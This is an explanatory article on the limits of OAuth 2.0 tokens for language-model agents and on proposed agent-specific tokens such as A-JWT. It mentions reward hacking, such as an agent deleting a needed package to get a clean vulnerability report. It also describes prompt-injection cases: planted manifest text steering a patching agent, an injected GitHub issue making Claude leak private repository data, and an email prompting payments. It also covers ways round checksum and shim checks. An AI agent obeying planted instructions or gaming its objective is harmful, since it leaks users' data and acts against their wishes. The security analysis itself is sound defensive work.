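# Why OAuth 2.0 access tokens fall short for language-model agents, and the token designs proposed in response

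## How OAuth 2.0 delegates access and what it expects of the client

OAuth 2.0 is a protocol that lets a user give an application limited access to an account on another service without giving it the account's password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it in October 2012 as RFC 6749, and it has since become the usual way to protect APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. The application receives an access token, a credential that it presents with each call. The token lists the kinds of action the user has permitted, and the service accepts calls of those kinds.

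OAuth leaves the application to choose which of the permitted calls to make. In most software, a programmer made that choice in advance. In an agent, a language model chooses the calls and their arguments while the program runs. The model may choose badly or follow instructions that an attacker planted in something it read, and every call may still fall within the token's permissions. Researchers and engineers have responded with tokens that carry information beyond a list of permissions, such as a fingerprint of the agent's configuration, a description of the task, or the user's signature on one particular action. All of these designs start from the ordinary OAuth token and the checks around it.

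### The four roles

Before OAuth, an application that needed a user's data typically asked for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012; RFC 6749) lists the drawbacks. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and it gained far more access than it needed. To shut out one application, the user had to change the password, which shut out all the others too.

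OAuth replaces the shared password with a separate credential and defines four roles. In Hardt's example, a user keeps photos at a photo-sharing service and wants a printing service to print them. The user is the resource owner, and the printing service is the client, the application that requests access. The resource server stores the photos and responds to requests for them. The authorization server signs the user in, obtains consent and issues tokens. One company may run both servers, even on a single machine.

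### One authorization-code grant, step by step

RFC 6749 defines several procedures, called grants, for obtaining a token. The authorization-code grant is the main one for a client acting for a user who is present to approve its access.

1. The developer of the printing service registers it with the authorization server. The record holds the client's type: confidential if it can keep a secret, as a program on a web server can, or public if it cannot, as an app on a phone cannot. It also holds the web address to which the server should send users back, and whatever else the server requires, such as a name, a website or a logo. The server issues a client identifier, which is not secret. A confidential client normally also has a password or a key pair with which to prove its identity.
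2. When the user asks for prints, the client sends the user's browser to the authorization server. The request contains the client identifier, the return address, a random value that ties the reply to this browser session, and the scope that the client wants. A scope is a list of strings whose meaning the authorization server defines. Here it might be the single string `photos.read`.
3. The authorization server signs the user in and shows a consent screen with the client's name and the access it wants. The user approves or refuses. The client never sees the password.
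4. If the user approves, the server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
5. The client sends the code straight to the authorization server, without the browser in between, and proves its identity. The server checks that it issued this code to this client and for this return address. It then returns an access token, which in Hardt's examples lasts an hour, and sometimes a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client can exchange for new access tokens.
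6. The client calls the resource server with the access token in a header of the request. The resource server checks the token and sends the photos.

OAuth sends only a short-lived code through the browser and the token over the direct connection, because browsers leak addresses through their history, through server logs and through the headers they send to other sites (Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2013, *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations*). The IETF's guidance of January 2025, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, adds a safeguard called PKCE. The client sends a hash of a random value in step 2 and the value itself in step 5, so that a thief who intercepts the code cannot redeem it.

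In step 6, RFC 6749 requires the resource server to check that the token is valid, that it has not expired, and that its scope covers the request, but it does not specify how. Under the stricter 2025 guidance, the server should check on every request that the token was meant for that server and for the requested action on the requested resource. In practice, a scope usually covers a kind of action, so a printing service with `photos.read` can fetch both the holiday pictures the user wants to print and the scan of a passport in the next folder.

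The user takes part only up to step 3. For the next hour the client can make any number of calls, and a refresh token extends that time without another consent screen. Some authorization servers also skip the screen when a client the user has already approved requests access again. The 2013 threat model gives as one reason for identifying the client that it "will be able to act without the user being present".

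### The client-credentials grant

RFC 6749 provides the client-credentials grant for programs that act for no particular user, such as a nightly job that copies a company's own records from one system to another. Only confidential clients may use it. The client proves its identity to the authorization server, names the scope it wants and receives a token, without a browser, consent screen or authorization code. The RFC restricts the grant to resources that the client itself controls, or to access arranged with the authorization server beforehand.

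A token from this grant represents the client alone. If a company uses one such token to run an assistant for a thousand employees, the resource server cannot determine from the token which employee asked for a given call, or whether any employee did.

### What a token contains

An access token can be a random string that the resource server looks up with the authorization server, or it can carry its own information. For the second kind, many systems use a JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of statements called claims that the authorization server signs. Decoded, the claims in the printing service's token might read:

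```json
{
  "iss": "auth.photos.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "api.photos.example",
  "client_id": "print-service",
  "exp": 1791360000,
  "scope": "photos.read",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I" }
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the authorization server. The subject, `sub`, is the user who owns the photos, and `client_id` identifies the printing service. The audience, `aud`, is the resource server the token is valid for; any other server should reject it. The expiry time, `exp`, counts seconds since the start of 1970 and here falls at 08:00 UTC on 7 October 2026. `scope` holds the permission from the consent screen. The confirmation claim, `cnf`, ties the token to a cryptographic key, in this case through a hash of the public key.

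The resource server can verify the signature with the authorization server's public key, without contacting that server. This makes signed tokens fast to check, but Lodderstedt and colleagues note in the threat model that it also makes them harder to revoke than tokens the resource server looks up. None of the claims above refers to the print order. The user may have asked for twelve pictures from one album, but that request stays inside the printing service.

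### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

Without `cnf`, the token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. Someone who copies it from a log file can use it until it expires. Hardt acknowledges that RFC 6749 gives the resource server no way to ensure that the client presenting a token is the one that received it.

Proof of possession closes the gap by tying the token to a private key that the caller must sign with. The 2025 guidance recommends it and names two mechanisms, one of which is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449). With DPoP, the client generates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a signature, and the authorization server writes a hash of the public key into `cnf`. With each later call, the client sends a second, small JWT that it signs itself. This proof contains the HTTP method, the address,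 the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The resource server verifies the signature, compares the key with the hash in `cnf`, and checks that the method and address match the call.

With DPoP, a thief who has only the token cannot use it. Stealing a proof as well helps little, because each proof is valid only for one HTTP method and one address, and only for a short time. But an intruder who controls the client can use its key to sign any request. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request. If a bank accepts all transfers at one address and reads the amount and payee from the body, the same proof would be valid for a transfer of 100 dollars to Bob or 10,000 dollars to a stranger.

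### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An agent acts through tool calls. The program around the model describes the available tools to it, such as "search mail" or "create payment". The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The program executes the request and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. In their research review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) count even a harmless read as a tool call that needs authorization. In OAuth terms, the program around the model is the client. It can hold the access token and attach it to the calls, so the model can direct the use of the token without ever receiving it.

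In larger systems, an agent called an orchestrator plans a task and hands parts of it to sub-agents, which may have their own instructions, memories and credentials. An OAuth extension called token exchange can record these hand-offs. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools and data. MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

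In a prompt injection, an attacker takes material the model will read and adds text that makes the model follow their instructions. An email inbox is an obvious route because the agent must be allowed to read it and anyone can send messages to it. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, since the attacker holds no token but gets the agent to use the user's.

### What RFC 6749 asks of a client

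In RFC 6749, the OAuth 2.0 specification, Hardt defines the client as an application that makes requests "on behalf of the resource owner and with its authorization", and adds that the term "does not imply any particular implementation characteristics". *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025), which proposes a token designed for agents, states that OAuth 2.0 "assumes deterministic clients", meaning clients whose fixed code determines in advance what they will do. However, the specification does not use the word "deterministic", and a printing service that chose photos at random could meet every requirement in it.

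Goswami also quotes wording that does not appear in RFC 6749, including a statement that the resource server "executes the request on behalf of the resource owner". In Hardt's definitions, the client acts on the owner's behalf, not the resource server. Goswami concludes from that statement that the resource server treats client and user as indistinguishable while the token lasts. This goes too far, because Hardt presents the separation of the two roles as OAuth's answer to the problems of shared passwords, and a JWT can identify user and client in separate claims, as the one above does.

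A better argument for Goswami's point is that the protocol does not check whether the client uses its token for the purpose the user had in mind. Registration establishes who the client is and where to send its users, but RFC 6749 requires no account of how the client will behave. At the consent screen, Hardt leaves the user "to review the information in the context of the current client" and decide. Once the user approves, the resource server checks the token's expiry and scope. No party other than the client compares a call with what the user wanted, so the user depends on the client to use the token as intended.

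OAuth 2.0 could reasonably rely on clients to behave predictably in 2012. Developers had written the code that fetched the photos, the same click led to much the same calls, and a reviewer could identify those calls by reading the code. Goswami also argues that the user's intent was implicit in the client's fixed code, so tokens did not need to include it. "Deterministic" is a fair description of this expected behavior, though the standard does not require it.

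The closest RFC 6749 comes to describing a system of several agents is a passage on clients with several components, such as a program on a web server paired with a part that runs in the browser. If the authorization server doesn't support such clients or give guidance on them, Hardt says the developer should register each component as a separate client, because components can differ in client type and security context, for instance in whether they can keep a secret.

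### Malicious and compromised clients

The 2013 OAuth 2.0 threat model by Lodderstedt and colleagues allows for dishonest clients. On native apps that trick users into typing their passwords, it says that "OAuth does not provide any protection against malicious applications" and that users must judge for themselves what they install. Against a client that pretends to be a trustworthy one, it recommends that the authorization server authenticate clients where it can, check the redirect URI, and tell the user the purpose, scope and duration of the access. It lists as a separate threat that users may not understand what they are granting. Its entry on abuse of a token by a legitimate client covers only a client that takes a token meant for one resource server to another, and the remedy is to restrict each token to particular servers. That entry does not cover a client that uses the right token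 at the right server for something the user never asked for.

Lodderstedt and colleagues take a more cautious view in their 2025 guidance. They observe that OAuth began with static relationships between clients and servers, set up in advance, but that many deployments now establish these relationships dynamically. Their threat model includes attackers who operate clients registered at the authorization server. They advise giving each token only the privileges its use requires, limited where possible to certain actions on certain resources. Developers can express those limits through scopes or a more detailed format called Rich Authorization Requests.

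Least privilege limits what a hijacked client can do. A client with only `photos.read` cannot delete the albums, and one whose token is limited to one album cannot reach the passport scan. But a hijacked client can still make any call its token allows, and the resource server will respond as it would if the user had asked for it.

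## How a language-model client departs from those expectations

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

The claim that OAuth 2.0 assumes deterministic clients conflates three properties. A client is repeatable if the same input always produces the same calls. Its behavior is fixed at registration if someone who reads the code beforehand can work out which calls it will make and when. It is faithful if the calls it makes are the ones its user wants. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) switches among the three. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the IETF, and specifies the Agentic JWT (A-JWT) design. Its introduction describes OAuth 2.0 as "designed for deterministic client applications" that run a "fixed workflow", while its abstract says OAuth assumes that clients "faithfully represent user intent".

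Repeatability matters least. A backup program that copies a user's photos in random order does no harm, even though it never makes the same sequence of calls twice. A payroll program infected with malware may pay the same stranger on the last day of every month. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. An operator can often turn off most of that randomness, but a model without randomness that follows a planted instruction once will tend to follow it whenever it reads the same text in the same setting. Goswami's draft lists "model non-determinism" among the things it does not address.

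A more serious departure is that an agent's behavior is not fixed at registration. Goswami points out in the 2025 paper that conventional programs were easy to audit and kept data and instructions clearly apart. If an email contains the words "delete everything", an ordinary mail program simply displays them. In an agent, the email and the user's request both reach the model as text, and the model may act on either. A reviewer can still read the agent's prompt and its list of tools, but these set only outer limits on the calls it may make.

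The standard's wording does not settle whether a client that works out its calls as it goes is legitimate. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2022), an IETF draft successor to OAuth 2.0, repeats Hardt's remark that "client" implies no particular implementation characteristics, such as whether the application runs on a server, a desktop or another device. That example concerns where a client runs, so the remark is weak evidence that anyone had considered this kind of client.

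Goswami's draft overstates how much OAuth trusted clients to be faithful. In a draft of the OAuth threat model, Lodderstedt describes scopes as a way to limit clients that the server or the user considers "less secure or trustworthy". OAuth did not test whether a client was faithful, but a code review could do so for a fixed program. A reviewer who saw that the printing service fetched only the photos the user had selected had good reason to trust it with the next order. An agent's good behavior on one order is much weaker evidence about the next, which may include text that nobody has reviewed. The argument for new kinds of token is therefore that a client may be unfaithful and that inspecting it in advance is now much less likely to reveal this.

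### A software-patching system with four agents

To test A-JWT, Goswami built a small system in which four agents share the work. When someone pushes a change to a code repository, the system looks for manifests, the files that list the outside packages a program depends on. It checks those packages against osv.dev, a public database of known vulnerabilities, and decides which problems to fix first. It then groups the fixes into pull requests (proposed changes to the code), opens them and merges them into the repository.

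| Agent | Work | Services it calls |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Makes the decisions and uses the other three agents as its tools | None |
| Planner | Looks up vulnerabilities, ranks them and plans the patches | GitHub, to read manifests; osv.dev |
| Classifier | Identifies which package ecosystem each manifest belongs to | osv.dev |
| Patcher | Edits files, opens pull requests and merges them | GitHub, with write permission |

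Only the patcher needs to change anything, but in the first phase of the experiment, Goswami gave the system ordinary JWTs obtained through the client-credentials grant, which represent the whole application. Such a token must include write access for the patcher to work. In this example, its scopes are `repo:write` and `vulnerability:read`, two names from Goswami's draft, and the user is the repository's owner, who wants vulnerable packages replaced and nothing else changed. A push starts each run, so the owner may not be watching, and the token doesn't record what the owner wants.

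Goswami lists twelve threats to such systems and reports that they exist with ordinary tokens. He gives no counts of attempts or successes and leaves the full results to a later publication, so the list is better read as an analysis of what can go wrong than as a measurement. Most of the failures described below appear on the list in some form.

### Six failures

An attacker might copy the application's bearer token from intercepted traffic or a memory dump and use it to change the repository. Conventional programs have the same weakness, and proof of possession is the remedy in both cases, so replay of stolen tokens gives little reason to design a new token for agents.

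The classifier might also use the patcher's credential. It needs access only to a public database, but it shares a process and client identifier with the patcher. If the surrounding program attaches the shared token to any call a model generates, the classifier can write to the repository. DPoP does not prevent this when the client has one key and signs for all its agents. Hardt's advice on clients with several components would partly help, since a separately registered classifier could have a token without `repo:write`. But agents in one process may still be able to reach each other's tokens and keys. A-JWT is meant to prevent this by giving each agent its own identity and key.

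Even with separate credentials, the classifier can cause the patcher to make a harmful edit. Goswami's draft opens with this case. Suppose an attacker has planted text in a manifest. The classifier reads it and includes a false instruction in its report, the supervisor passes the report on, and the patcher changes a critical system file. The patcher has used its own credential for a kind of call it is allowed to make. Surapani and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a malicious instruction copied itself from one agent to the next. Each agent can authenticate correctly and still pass the instruction on.

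Goswami blames this failure on the bearer token, which does not cryptographically link the user's intent to the agent's actions. Such a link would help only if the recorded intent were specific enough to rule out the harmful edit. A record that allows the patcher to modify files in this repository would permit it.

An agent may also skip a required step. The draft includes Goswami's sample workflow for a similar patching system, with five steps: analyze the manifest, create a patch plan, pass an approval gate, apply the patch and verify it. The patcher might go straight from the plan to the patch because the model classified the fix as urgent, or because someone had planted a false notice of approval. The approval gate is inside the application. GitHub receives a valid token with `repo:write` and cannot determine from it whether anyone approved the change.

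Conventional software can fail like this too, and Goswami cites as a precedent a flaw in online shops that let buyers bypass payment. Developers can fix such a flaw by adding the missing check in code, and agent developers can do the same in the program around the model. But if the order of steps is only an instruction in the prompt, the model may fail to follow it on any run. A-JWT offers an optional safeguard outside the client, in which the authorization server checks which steps are complete before it issues a token.

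Planted text can also change the details of an otherwise authorized step. Suppose the owner has approved the plan, the genuine patcher holds its own credential, and the workflow has reached the patching step. Text in a package's release notes could then lead the patcher to edit a different file or install a different version. Similarly, planted text could lead a payment agent to change an amount. Any check that covers only the agent, its key and the current step would allow these calls.

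Finally, the model may err even without an attacker. The patcher may misread a version number and install a release that breaks the program. It may also reach its goal in a way the owner would reject. For example, it could get a clean vulnerability report by deleting a package from the manifest, even if the program still needs that package. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey of reward hacking, the tendency of AI systems to satisfy the objective their developers measure while defeating the one the developers intended. They conclude that an agent's internal objective cannot reliably substitute for what its user authorized.

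Goswami's list has no separate entry for ordinary model errors, and the draft excludes "LLM safety". A-JWT can help establish that the genuine patcher made an edit at the proper step, but not that the edit was good.

### The GitHub MCP demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents an agent misusing access that its user had properly granted. Invariant, an AI security company, connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account had a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and Invariant posted one that contained a prompt injection.

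The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request on the public one. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

Invariant attributes the leak to the design of the agent system, not to a flaw in GitHub's server code. The German technology site heise online likewise notes in *Attack via GitHub MCP server* that the attack uses no bug in the server. The connection allowed the agent to read the private repositories and to write to the public one, and the harm came from doing these in sequence. Surapani and colleagues give the similar example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, where a rule applied to each call separately may allow both.

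This is a single demonstration on repositories prepared for the purpose. It shows that the attack is possible with a model Invariant considered highly aligned, but it gives no success rate and did not involve a real victim. Invariant also sells tools of the kind it recommends. The leak also depended on the user's habits, because Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gives no figure.

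A narrower grant would have prevented this leak. The user asked about one public repository, and an agent with access only to that repository could not have read the others. Invariant recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need. It also proposes a rule, enforced while the agent runs, that allows only one repository per session, arguing that conventional token permissions are often too rigid. The case is good evidence that people give agents more access than a task requires, but weaker evidence that scopes could never have expressed the right limit.

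An SC Media article on how companies manage agents' access reports that most organizations grant broad access at the start because asking for new authorization whenever an agent needs a different scope is too disruptive. An agent may not know what access it needs until it is well into a task, which makes it more tempting to grant too much.

### Why finer scopes do not close the gap

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that defining narrower scopes is not a general solution to the problems caused by broad ones. It divides a call into an operator, which is the kind of action, and operands, which are the arguments. In "transfer 100 dollars from my account to Bob", the operator is the transfer, and the operands are the account, the amount and the recipient. An OAuth scope usually covers only the operator, so the bank asks whether the agent may make transfers, and the user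 must grant that broad permission or give up the task.

Their argument has three parts. The first is that operands combine. If a call has *k* operands and the *i*-th can take *nᵢ* values, a set of scopes that covers every exact call needs

*N* = *n₁* × *n₂* × … × *nₖ*

entries. Suppose the patcher works on 40 repositories, each with 25 files it might edit, and could install any of 60 package versions. That already makes 60,000 scopes, which nobody could usefully list on a consent screen. Leaving out an operand shortens the list, but the agent is then free to choose any value for it.

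Amounts cause a second problem because they vary over a continuous range. A service would have to divide the range into bands, each with a scope such as `transfer_up_to_500`. An agent with that scope can send 499 dollars when the user asked for 100. Narrower bands reduce the possible excess but require more scopes. The agent can also send the money to any recipient unless the scope specifies one.

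The third part is the hardest to answer because some values do not exist when the user gives consent. Sharma and colleagues use the request "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". If the balance is 400 dollars, the correct payment is exactly 100 dollars. Chase cannot put that amount in a scope beforehand because it depends on a balance that Citi has not yet reported. The patching system has the same problem. The owner wants a version without known vulnerabilities, but the planner cannot determine which versions qualify until it queries osv.dev.

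Rich Authorization Requests, OAuth's more detailed format for permissions, let a client ask for approval of a specific amount and recipient. For a single transfer of 100 dollars to Bob, this seems to answer the objection, because the user approves one transfer and the bank can compare the call with the approved details. Sharma and colleagues argue that, without some notion of the whole task, each call still needs its own permission, so the user ends up confirming every step. Of the 100 legitimate tasks in their benchmark, 44 take at least three tool calls and 26 at least five. Some of those calls use intermediate results that the user never specified.

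They expect users who receive a stream of such requests to turn on automatic approval. This agrees with Invariant's remark about "Always Allow", although neither source measures how often it happens. The owner of the patched repository could wait until the planner has finished and then approve one exact change to one file. That permission would be precise, but granting it would require the owner's attention on each run, and saving that attention is much of the system's purpose.

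The argument therefore applies to long tasks and to values that emerge along the way, and does not rule out detailed permissions for a few important calls whose values are known. Sharma and colleagues also test the weakness directly with calls that keep the operator but change the operands, and report that operator-level scopes allowed every call.

Vague requests are a separate difficulty. Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's request is unambiguous, and even then an ordinary scope permits too much. Surapani and colleagues describe the more usual case, where a user writes "triage these tickets" and leaves the model to infer a series of operations. No list of correct operands exists until someone decides what the user's goal implies. They add that a scope such as `files.read` does not specify the task's purpose, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients, the number of calls or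 when the task is done.

### The confused deputy

Many security engineers would recognize most of this as an old problem, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that another party tricks into using them for that party's purposes. The program holds several kinds of authority and cannot determine which should apply to a given request. The patcher is a confused deputy when it uses its write access to carry out an instruction that originated in an attacker's manifest.

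Aaron Parecki, director of identity standards at the identity company Okta, makes a broader version of this point in the SC Media article. He says companies got away with poor practices for years because of the scale at which they operated, and he says of the problems around AI that "it's not actually that it's new; it's just happening faster". The article's examples are long-lived API keys, standing privileges and connections that administrators cannot see. Goswami's description of agents that can issue thousands of API calls an hour without human oversight supports Parecki's emphasis on speed.

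Parecki's examples differ from the patcher's bad edit, however. As a remedy, he promotes Cross App Access, an Okta-backed OAuth extension that routes connections through a company's identity provider, where administrators can log them and apply policy. It also lets an agent request a narrower token for each need. This should help with hidden connections and excessive grants, but it would not show GitHub whether the patcher had chosen the right file within a repository it was allowed to change.

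Surapani and colleagues accept that the underlying principles are old and claim no new ones, but they identify three ways an agent differs from the confused deputy of operating-system security. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. The authority behind a call is spread across users, operators, agents and services. The attacker's request arrives as text in a document or email, whereas a conventional deputy receives an explicit call.

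Their example shows how the second and third differences work together. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The service that receives the call can authenticate the caller but cannot determine that an outsider's email prompted the call.

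The probabilistic element changes what counts as an adequate defense. Developers can fix a conventional deputy so that it refuses a particular trick every time. Training a model to resist planted instructions lowers the rate at which it obeys them, and Surapani and colleagues warn that even a residual rate of a few percent is too high for actions that nobody can undo, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

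1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With an illustrative *p* of 2 percent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 64 percent after 50 attempts and 87 percent after 100. Real attempts may not be independent, and a service may notice the failed ones, but sending another email takes an attacker very little effort.

A low attack success rate also doesn't show how much damage one success would cause. Surapani and colleagues describe two injection benchmarks: InjecAgent, which separates attacks that cause direct harm from those that extract data, and AgentDojo, which tests entire tasks in which some tool results contain hostile text. They want such tests to also record what authority an attacker can use when the model follows an injected instruction. A classifier that follows one injected instruction in ten but can only read a public database may be less dangerous than a patcher that follows one in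 a thousand.

Some older remedies still apply. In an object-capability system, a component can exercise only the authority for which it holds a specific reference. The classifier could have the patcher change a file on its behalf only by giving the patcher a reference with write access to that file, and the classifier has no such reference. This design addresses the confused deputy problem without requiring anyone to recognize hostile text. But Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 primary sources and found no agent framework that enforces this discipline from user to tool, and no work on how it would fit tasks described in ordinary language.

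Such a reference can limit the patcher to one manifest, but it does not determine what the patcher writes there, so planted text could still make it choose a harmful package version. The confused-deputy account is also of little help when the model makes a mistake. If the patcher installs a broken release without being misled by planted text, it is acting for the right person with authority that person gave it. To catch the error, something outside the model would need information about which version the owner would have accepted, or at least a way to test the patcher's choice.

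## Identifying an agent by a hash of its prompt, tools and configuration

A-JWT (Goswami, 2025) gives each agent in an application its own identity, so GitHub can tell the patcher's calls from the classifier's. The identity is a checksum, a short value computed from the agent's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), tools and model settings.

### Computing and registering the checksum

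Before an agent can obtain tokens, its operator registers it with the authorization server:

1. A library inside the client application, which Goswami calls the shim, collects the agent's name, system prompt, list of tools and settings.
2. The shim converts these into a standard form and hashes the result with SHA-256, a function that turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.
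3. The application sends the full configuration to the authorization server, along with a public key for the agent. In Goswami's reference implementation, this step needs an administrator's token.
4. The server computes the checksum again from the configuration, rejects it if the registry already contains the same value, and otherwise stores a record.

The authorization server therefore holds the full prompt, but the tokens it issues contain only the hash, so resource servers never see the prompt itself. For a simplified patcher, the input to the hash might be:

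```json
{
  "config": { "model_name": "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022", "temperature": 0.0 },
  "id": "vulnerability-patcher-v1",
  "prompt": "Patch vulnerable packages.\nAlways verify changes before committing.",
  "tools": [
    {
      "description": "Create a patch for a package",
      "name": "create_patch",
      "signature": "(package, current_version, target_version)"
    }
  ]
}
```

A small change to the input produces a very different hash. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with `d7a8fbb3`, but with a full stop added it begins with `ef537f25`. If a developer changes "Always" to "Never" in the patcher's prompt, about half of the 256 bits change. The next token request fails with the error `agent_checksum_mismatch`, and the operator must register the new configuration as version 2. The hash does not show how much has changed or whether it matters,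 so correcting a spelling mistake causes the same error as removing the instruction to verify changes.

This check guards against accidents and unreviewed edits, such as a developer adding a tool to a live system without telling anyone, or a release shipping with a test version of the prompt. Each token also contains a registration number, so an administrator can revoke the tokens of a single version of an agent.

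Goswami acknowledges that re-registration is a burden and suggests automating it in the pipeline that tests and deploys the software. But then anyone who can get a prompt change through the pipeline also gets it registered, so the check is only as strict as the review before deployment. The Goswami draft of June 2026 (version -01) also has the server accept only the latest registration. Large services usually replace running copies of a program gradually. Once version 2 of an agent is registered, any copy still running version 1 could no longer obtain tokens.

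### Normalization and tool-checksum levels

Without a standard form, an agent could fail the check because one machine ends its lines differently from another. The draft's rules for prompts convert Windows line endings, strip spaces from both ends of every line and remove blank lines. The shim sorts tools by name. It also removes parameters that agent frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI add to a tool for their own use, including `config`, `callbacks` and `run_id`, so that the same tool has the same signature in each framework.

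Goswami defines two kinds of checksum for tools. The default shallow checksum covers a tool's name, description and parameters. The optional deep checksum also covers the source code of the tool's function. For deep checksums, the shim parses the code into a syntax tree, discards comments and embedded documentation, and writes the tree back out in a uniform layout.

| Change | Shallow checksum | Deep checksum |
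|---|---|---|
| "Always" becomes "Never" in the prompt | Different | Different |
| New blank lines in the prompt | Same | Same |
| Temperature, the setting for randomness, goes from 0.0 to 0.2 | Different | Different |
| New wording in a tool's description | Different | Different |
| New comment in a tool's code | Same | Same |
| New logic in a tool's code | Same | Different |
| Planted instruction in a manifest that the agent reads | Same | Same |
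| Provider changes the model but keeps its name | Same | Same |

Some of these rules also hide meaningful changes. If a prompt contains an example in YAML or another format where indentation matters, someone can change the example's structure without changing the checksum. The filter for framework parameters matches by name and also removes `tags` and `metadata`, which a tool might use for real data. A deep checksum covers a tool's function but not the functions and packages it calls. At the default level, the checksum covers no tool code, so an attacker could rewrite `create_patch` to insert a back door and the agent would still pass the check. The draft's error message nevertheless describes a mismatch as a "code integrity violation".

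The draft also describes two incompatible ways to compute the checksum. Its text requires the JSON format of RFC 8785, which has no optional spaces and writes a temperature of 0.0 as `0`. Its sample code uses Python's ordinary JSON function, which adds spaces and writes `0.0`. The code also names several fields differently. A client built from the text and a server built from the code would compute different checksums for the same agent, so every registered agent would fail the check. Goswami could easily correct this.

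The rule against duplicate checksums, which Goswami says prevents impersonation, does not stop an impostor from copying the patcher's prompt and tools and registering them under a new name. The agent's name is part of the hashed input, so the copy gets a new checksum, which the rule accepts. The main obstacle to that impostor is that registering requires an administrator's token.

### The agent_checksum grant

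A registered agent obtains tokens through a new OAuth grant type called `agent_checksum`. When the patcher is about to call GitHub, the shim computes the checksum of its current configuration and sends it to the authorization server with the agent's name, the requested scopes and the target resource server. The authorization server compares the submitted checksum with the one registered for that agent. If the application uses A-JWT's optional workflow tracking, the authorization server also checks the current step. It then issues an intent token, which normally lasts five minutes and contains the agent's name, checksum and public key.

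Goswami presents the grant as a way for agents to prove who they are without client credentials, but every intent token contains the checksum, so any resource server that receives one can read it. An attacker who has seen one of the patcher's tokens can copy the 64-character checksum into a new request. Goswami addresses this by requiring the application to authenticate the request as well, for example with an ordinary client-level access token. He describes this as two-factor authentication, with one factor identifying the application and the other identifying the agent inside it. The client-level token keeps outsiders out, but the checksum adds little against an attacker who already controls the application, because that attacker has the client-level token too.

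GitHub, as the resource server, can verify the authorization server's signature, but it cannot reconstruct the prompt from the checksum. The draft allows resource servers to compare the checksum with a list of known agents but doesn't require it. In practice, GitHub would rely on the authorization server's conclusion that the agent was the registered patcher.

### Separating agents in one process

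A-JWT applies proof of possession to each agent separately so that the classifier cannot use a token issued to the patcher. Each agent has its own short-lived Ed25519 key pair, and the authorization server ties the agent's intent tokens to the public key. If the classifier presents the patcher's token but signs with its own key, the signature does not match the public key tied to the token.

The paper describes these signatures with the headers of HTTP Message Signatures, which it cites as RFC 9440. The correct number is RFC 9421; RFC 9440 is about passing client certificates between servers. HTTP Message Signatures can cover a hash of the request's body, which would prevent someone from changing the amount or file name after the agent had signed the request. A DPoP proof does not cover the body. Goswami does not specify which parts of the request the agent must sign, and the later draft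 suggests DPoP as one option. The draft also lets the resource server skip the signature check, in which case the intent token works as a bearer token.

The draft stores one public key with each registration and rejects a new registration whose checksum already exists, so an operator can't replace a key without also changing the agent's configuration. A second running copy of the patcher can't register its own key either, so the copies would have to share one.

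Separate keys help only if the shim can identify which agent is making a call. A name supplied with the call would be easy to fake, so Goswami uses a "bridge identifier", a feature of the program, such as a class or function, that exists both when the application starts and when the agent runs. For each token request, the shim inspects the chain of function calls that led to it, finds the class or function and looks up the agent it belongs to.

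Goswami calls the context that the shim inspects unforgeable. This is plausible if the classifier's model can only output tool calls, since a model cannot change the call stack by writing text, but less so if an agent has a tool that runs arbitrary code or the application has loaded a malicious package. The reference implementation is in Python, where code can replace functions and read objects that belong to other parts of the same process, including private keys in memory.

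The paper is also inconsistent about how the shim gets the checksum. In one passage, the shim computes a new checksum for each token request. In another, it uses the bridge identifier to retrieve one computed earlier. A stored checksum would not detect that someone had altered the prompt in memory after the program started, which is one of the attacks Goswami lists.

As a last safeguard, the shim in the paper sends a hash of its own code in a header called `X-Shim-Checksum`. The authorization server keeps a list of hashes for official releases and publishes it for resource servers. This should catch an outdated or accidentally modified copy. But a malicious shim can send the published hash of the official version, since the shim reports its own hash. The June 2026 draft still lists shim integrity as a protection but doesn't define this header or the bridge identifier.

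### What a matching checksum establishes

An accepted checksum shows that the client sent the registered value. If the shim computes and reports the checksum correctly, the agent's declared configuration has not changed since registration, but it may still be unsafe. A prompt that tells the patcher to install the newest release of everything without testing can have a valid checksum. Even with a good prompt, the model can misread a version number.

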